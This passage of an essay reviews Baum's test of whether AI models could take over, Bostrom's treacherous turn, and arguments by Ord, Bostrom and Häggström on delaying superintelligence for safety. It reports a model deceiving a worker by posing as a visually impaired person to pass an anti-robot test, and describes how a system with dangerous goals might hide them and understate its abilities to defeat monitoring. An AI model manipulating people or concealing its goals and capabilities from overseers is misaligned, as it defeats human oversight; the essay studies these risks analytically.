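4. Hacking: it can exploit security flaws for its own purposes.
5. Technology research: it can invent things that give it power over humans.
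6. Economic productivity: it can earn money, or make human workers unnecessary.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues something that would lead it to take over, with catastrophic results.

The six capabilities come from Bostrom's 2014 book, so Baum is in effect holding real systems up against Bostrom's hypothetical one. He writes the risk as

R = P_T(C1…C6) × P_K(C7),

where P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over and P_K is the probability that it would then do so and cause a catastrophe. He warns that the list may be neither necessary nor sufficient, and he doesn't put numbers into the formula.

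Baum compared the list with published studies of the AI models of the time. Strategizing was the largest gap. For example, when researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, it produced "We need both to survive", which is nonsense in reverse. Models had generated practice problems to improve their own coding, but only in narrow areas. In hacking and chemistry, they served as tools for people. They seemed stronger at social manipulation, as one model got a worker to solve an anti-robot test by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. Baum judged the probability that these models could take over to be low, "perhaps very low".

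He was less reassuring about the models' goals. A model built to predict text could, in principle, aim to use the whole world's resources for predicting text. The models may have understood too little of the world to develop that aim, in which case they also understood too little to take over. A model that understood enough to take over might also have dangerous goals, so the two factors in Baum's formula could rise together.

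Because of the gap he found, he advised governments and companies to monitor the seven characteristics and adopt measures that are useful anyway, such as stronger institutions for governing AI. He advised them to hold back extreme measures until warning signs appear. One example he gave is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide moratorium on new models, backed if necessary by airstrikes on data centers, which might itself raise the risk of nuclear war. If warning signs did appear, the response could include halting research until the danger was resolved.

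### The same test in 2026

Baum's verdict was reasonable for the systems he examined, but it is now out of date, since AI has improved in most of the capabilities he listed. He also thought that deep learning, the method behind those models, probably had fundamental limits, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed and that the models had already produced surprises.

He wrote that intelligence amplification would be a much bigger concern if models did most of the leading research on models. In hacking and technology research, he distinguished models that help people from models that act on their own to gain power. A model that finds security flaws for a human researcher is still a tool, however skilled it is. Economic productivity would reach the level he worried about if machines could run the whole economy without people. A capability can therefore grow a great deal without reaching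 the level a takeover might need.

Researchers can test capabilities directly, but they have much poorer evidence about P_K. Baum described the models as black boxes that even their designers do not fully understand, and noted that studying their answers to users gives limited insight into their goals. If the risk is low mainly because P_T is low, it may not stay low as capabilities grow.

Bostrom's treacherous turn makes monitoring even harder, because a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them and perhaps to understate its abilities. Baum acknowledges that this is difficult to rule out. Monitoring therefore works better for capabilities that companies use openly, such as research and coding, than for goals. Bostrom now writes on his home page that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off" and that people mostly wasted the years since his 2014 book.

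Baum did not say how much change should count as a warning sign, so it is easy to agree with his advice and put off acting on it. But he asked people to look for significant increases in the capabilities on his list, and several of them have grown. By his test, the case for holding off on stronger measures is weaker than it was in 2024.

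## What the paper implies for AI safety and for the timing of advanced AI

Baum and colleagues write that the relative importance of reducing catastrophic risks, developing transformative technologies and launching space missions depends on particulars, including timing, and they do not rank AI safety against other ways of improving the long-term future. Any more definite conclusion about AI safety is an inference from their five priorities and, like them, depends on time-neutral total utilitarianism.

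### AI safety and the five priorities

AI safety serves priority A if it prevents extinction, and priority B if it prevents the permanent ruin of civilization. Accepting B may give someone a strong reason to prevent an AI disaster that leaves survivors, which they would have little reason to prevent if they accepted only A.

Priority C combines two goals that can conflict, hastening a breakthrough and making sure that it improves welfare. When the breakthrough is advanced AI, the second goal is largely a matter of AI safety, which includes preventing negative-value trajectories. But hastening the breakthrough may leave less time for safety work. The paper's condition for C is that breakthroughs can come before a catastrophe, which makes sense if the two are separate events. For example, a society that learns early how to deflect asteroids is safer. But a misaligned superintelligence would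 be both the breakthrough and the catastrophe, so developing it sooner would not protect anyone.

Developing advanced AI sooner could still help if the AI turned out well, because it might protect people from other dangers. Baum and his co-authors point out that early breakthroughs could make many catastrophe scenarios less important, and that an early catastrophe could prevent the breakthroughs. Whether to hasten advanced AI therefore depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much it would improve safety.

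If AIs run space colonies or live in them, AI safety also serves the second half of D, which is making sure that colonization improves welfare. Someone who accepts E because nobody can predict effects a million years away still has a reason to support AI safety, since an AI catastrophe would kill or harm people alive now.

### What a delay does to the curve

The 2019 paper sketches four ways in which a civilization could grow after a technological transformation or the start of space colonization. Each compares a civilization that starts on time with one that starts *n* units of time later. Both double in size every unit, so they follow the curves 2^t and 2^(t−n). While both are growing, the later civilization is half the size of the other if it starts one unit late, and an eighth of the size if it starts three units late.

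| How growth ends | The paper's example in space | Effect of starting late |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | Expansion across the cosmos never slows | Smaller by the same factor forever |
| At a fixed size | Civilization has reached every habitable planet in the galaxy | Same size in the end, but later |
| At a fixed date | The expansion of the universe has put the remaining galaxies out of reach | Permanently smaller |
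| At a fixed date, with a crash | The cosmos becomes uninhabitable | Smaller until the crash |

In the paper, delay lowers the long-term trajectory in every case except one, where civilization grows to a fixed size. Delay doesn't change the size civilization reaches in that case, but if civilization ends on a fixed date, it still reduces the total accumulated, because a late starter has less time at full size. Total utilitarians care about this total, so for them the delay is still a loss, though usually a small one. A civilization that starts a century late and would otherwise have spent a million years at full size loses about 0.01% of its total.

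Baum, Salmela and their co-authors expect a civilization confined to Earth to follow this fixed-size curve until the planet becomes uninhabitable, so it would lose very little from delay. The case is less clear for a civilization that spreads through space, since its settled core may be full while its frontier is still growing. Even then, they give a geometric reason to expect growth slower than exponential. A civilization that expands in all directions at a fixed maximum speed fills a sphere, whose volume grows only with the cube of its radius.

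### Measuring the area under the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, cites the 2019 paper and develops its curves into a method of calculation. His vertical axis shows the value that humanity achieves per year. The area under the curve is then the total value of the future. This works for any theory on which value adds up over time, but not, for example, for one that cares about the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. He uses these symbols:

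- v₀ is the value per year today.
- v_τ is the value per year at the end of humanity's future.
- τ is the number of years until that end.
- v̄ is the average value per year until then, so the total is v̄ × τ.

Suppose that all progress moves forward by a small amount of time, δt years. If humanity's end date is fixed, perhaps by the Sun, people skip δt years at today's level and gain δt years at the final level:

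value of the advance ≈ (v_τ − v₀) × δt.

If progress itself brings about the end, for example through a dangerous invention, the end moves forward as well. People still skip the years at today's level but gain nothing in return:

value of the advance ≈ −v₀ × δt.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares advancing progress when this also brings the end forward to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. If we don't know whether the end date is fixed or would move forward too, an advance is good on average only if the probability of a fixed date is greater than v₀/v_τ, the value of a present year divided by the value of a final year. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, that probability must exceed 10%.

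A delay is an advance with a negative δt, so the signs reverse. If advanced AI would end humanity soon after its invention, delaying it by ten years gains ten more years at roughly today's level. That is worth having but tiny compared with a long future. Delay could be worth much more if people used the time to make the AI safe, because that would improve the odds of having a long future.

To value better odds, Ord treats the near-term risk as if it all occurred now, and counts the future after an existential catastrophe as worth nothing. If an action multiplies the probability of survival by γp, then

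value of the action = (γp − 1) × v̄ × τ.

For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% makes γp equal to 81/80, or 1.0125. If humanity would otherwise spend a million years on a plateau far above today's level, the improvement is worth 0.0125 × 1,000,000, or 12,500 average years. A one-year advance with a fixed end date is worth only about one average year. Even a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival from 80% to just over 80.0008%.

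The answer is very different if value grows exponentially up to a fixed end date. A delay of one doubling time then halves value at every later moment, which roughly halves the total. To make up for that, the delay would have to double the probability of survival, which is impossible if the probability is already 80%. If value doubled every 20 years, raising the probability from 80% to 81% would justify a delay of only about four months.

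Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long, and suggests that the value of a civilization spreading through space might instead grow with the cube of time. The final level of value would then be four times the average. Over a million years, the extra percentage point of survival would still be worth about 3,000 times as much as a one-year advance. The case for putting safety first therefore holds even with considerable uncertainty about how value grows.

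The case for delay is weaker against another objection, that waiting exposes people to other dangers for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that dangers unrelated to AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A ten-year delay would then lower the odds of survival by about 1%, which is roughly a thousand times worse than losing ten years of a million-year plateau. The delay would be worthwhile only if it improved the odds of surviving AI by more than about 1%. Ord cites fossil evidence that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so a risk of 0.1% a year would have to come mostly from human activity, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

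Ord also considers advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. This could avoid the conflict within priority C, because people could speed up safety research, or defenses against pathogens, without speeding up the most dangerous AI systems. It works only to the extent that the two can be separated, and research that makes an AI more reliable may also make it more capable.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

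Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about timing in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10²³ biological humans at a time. On that estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

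Bostrom argued that these numbers support safety, even though they appear to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. Like Ord's plateau example, this calculation assumes that a late start loses only the time of the delay. If growth continued exponentially until the end, a delay of 10 million years would lose far more than the reduction in risk would gain.

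Bostrom added that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short, and a delay is also bad if they die of old age before advanced technology can save them. He concluded that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the harm of delay.

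### How long should people now alive wait?

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

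(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on what the medicine can do. If it added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33%.

In later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of about nine years and a launch at about 19% risk. If the risk falls by only 1% of its current level each year, the best choice is to launch immediately at 50% risk, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Very long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

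A more elaborate model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build that system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Actual pauses have been shorter. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

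Bostrom's basic formula probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a ten-year delay, so using realistic ages would tend to favor longer waits, at least for the population as a whole. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick would still have reason to want an earlier launch. He also accepts that an effective treatment for aging, developed without superintelligence, could justify waiting much longer.

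He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and excludes digital minds and other unusual considerations. He also warns that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and that a badly designed pause could move development into secret or military programs, or let computing power build up and make later progress more abrupt. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

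His models are also limited because they treat death as the worst outcome of a launch, whereas Baum and colleagues (2019) allow for futures that are worse than no experience at all. Any real chance that existing people would have to live through such a future would lower the risk worth taking, even on a person-affecting view.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom has not contradicted himself, since the 2003 paper had already said that a person-affecting view gives more weight to speed. But Häggström objects to his publishing the person-affecting half of the analysis first and leaving future generations for later, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he addresses them.

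Häggström also argues that the models misrepresent what people alive today want. He cares about future generations, and a calculation limited to the welfare of existing people omits that preference. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom has no evidence that people would accept the trade either.

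A rough extension of Bostrom's simplest model shows how much the first of these preferences could matter. If each person values the survival of future generations as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and expects those generations to exist unless the launch kills everyone, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 49%. If they value it ten times that much, the limit is about 9%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care almost nothing about whether anyone comes after them.

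Bostrom has answered similar critics. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but says it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it helps to study the parts separately. His earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which counts possible future people. He thinks governments are even further from acting on that view, since they spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. This is a reasonable defense of writing the paper, but a weaker one of using its numbers to guide policy, because people can care far less about future generations than a total utilitarian does and still care enough to change the answer.

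Häggström's remaining objection is about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks its developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this objection harder to dismiss. A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation merely because it would raise the patient's expected years of life; the patient has to accept the risk. The people who launched a superintelligence would also be risking the lives of everyone who had refused.
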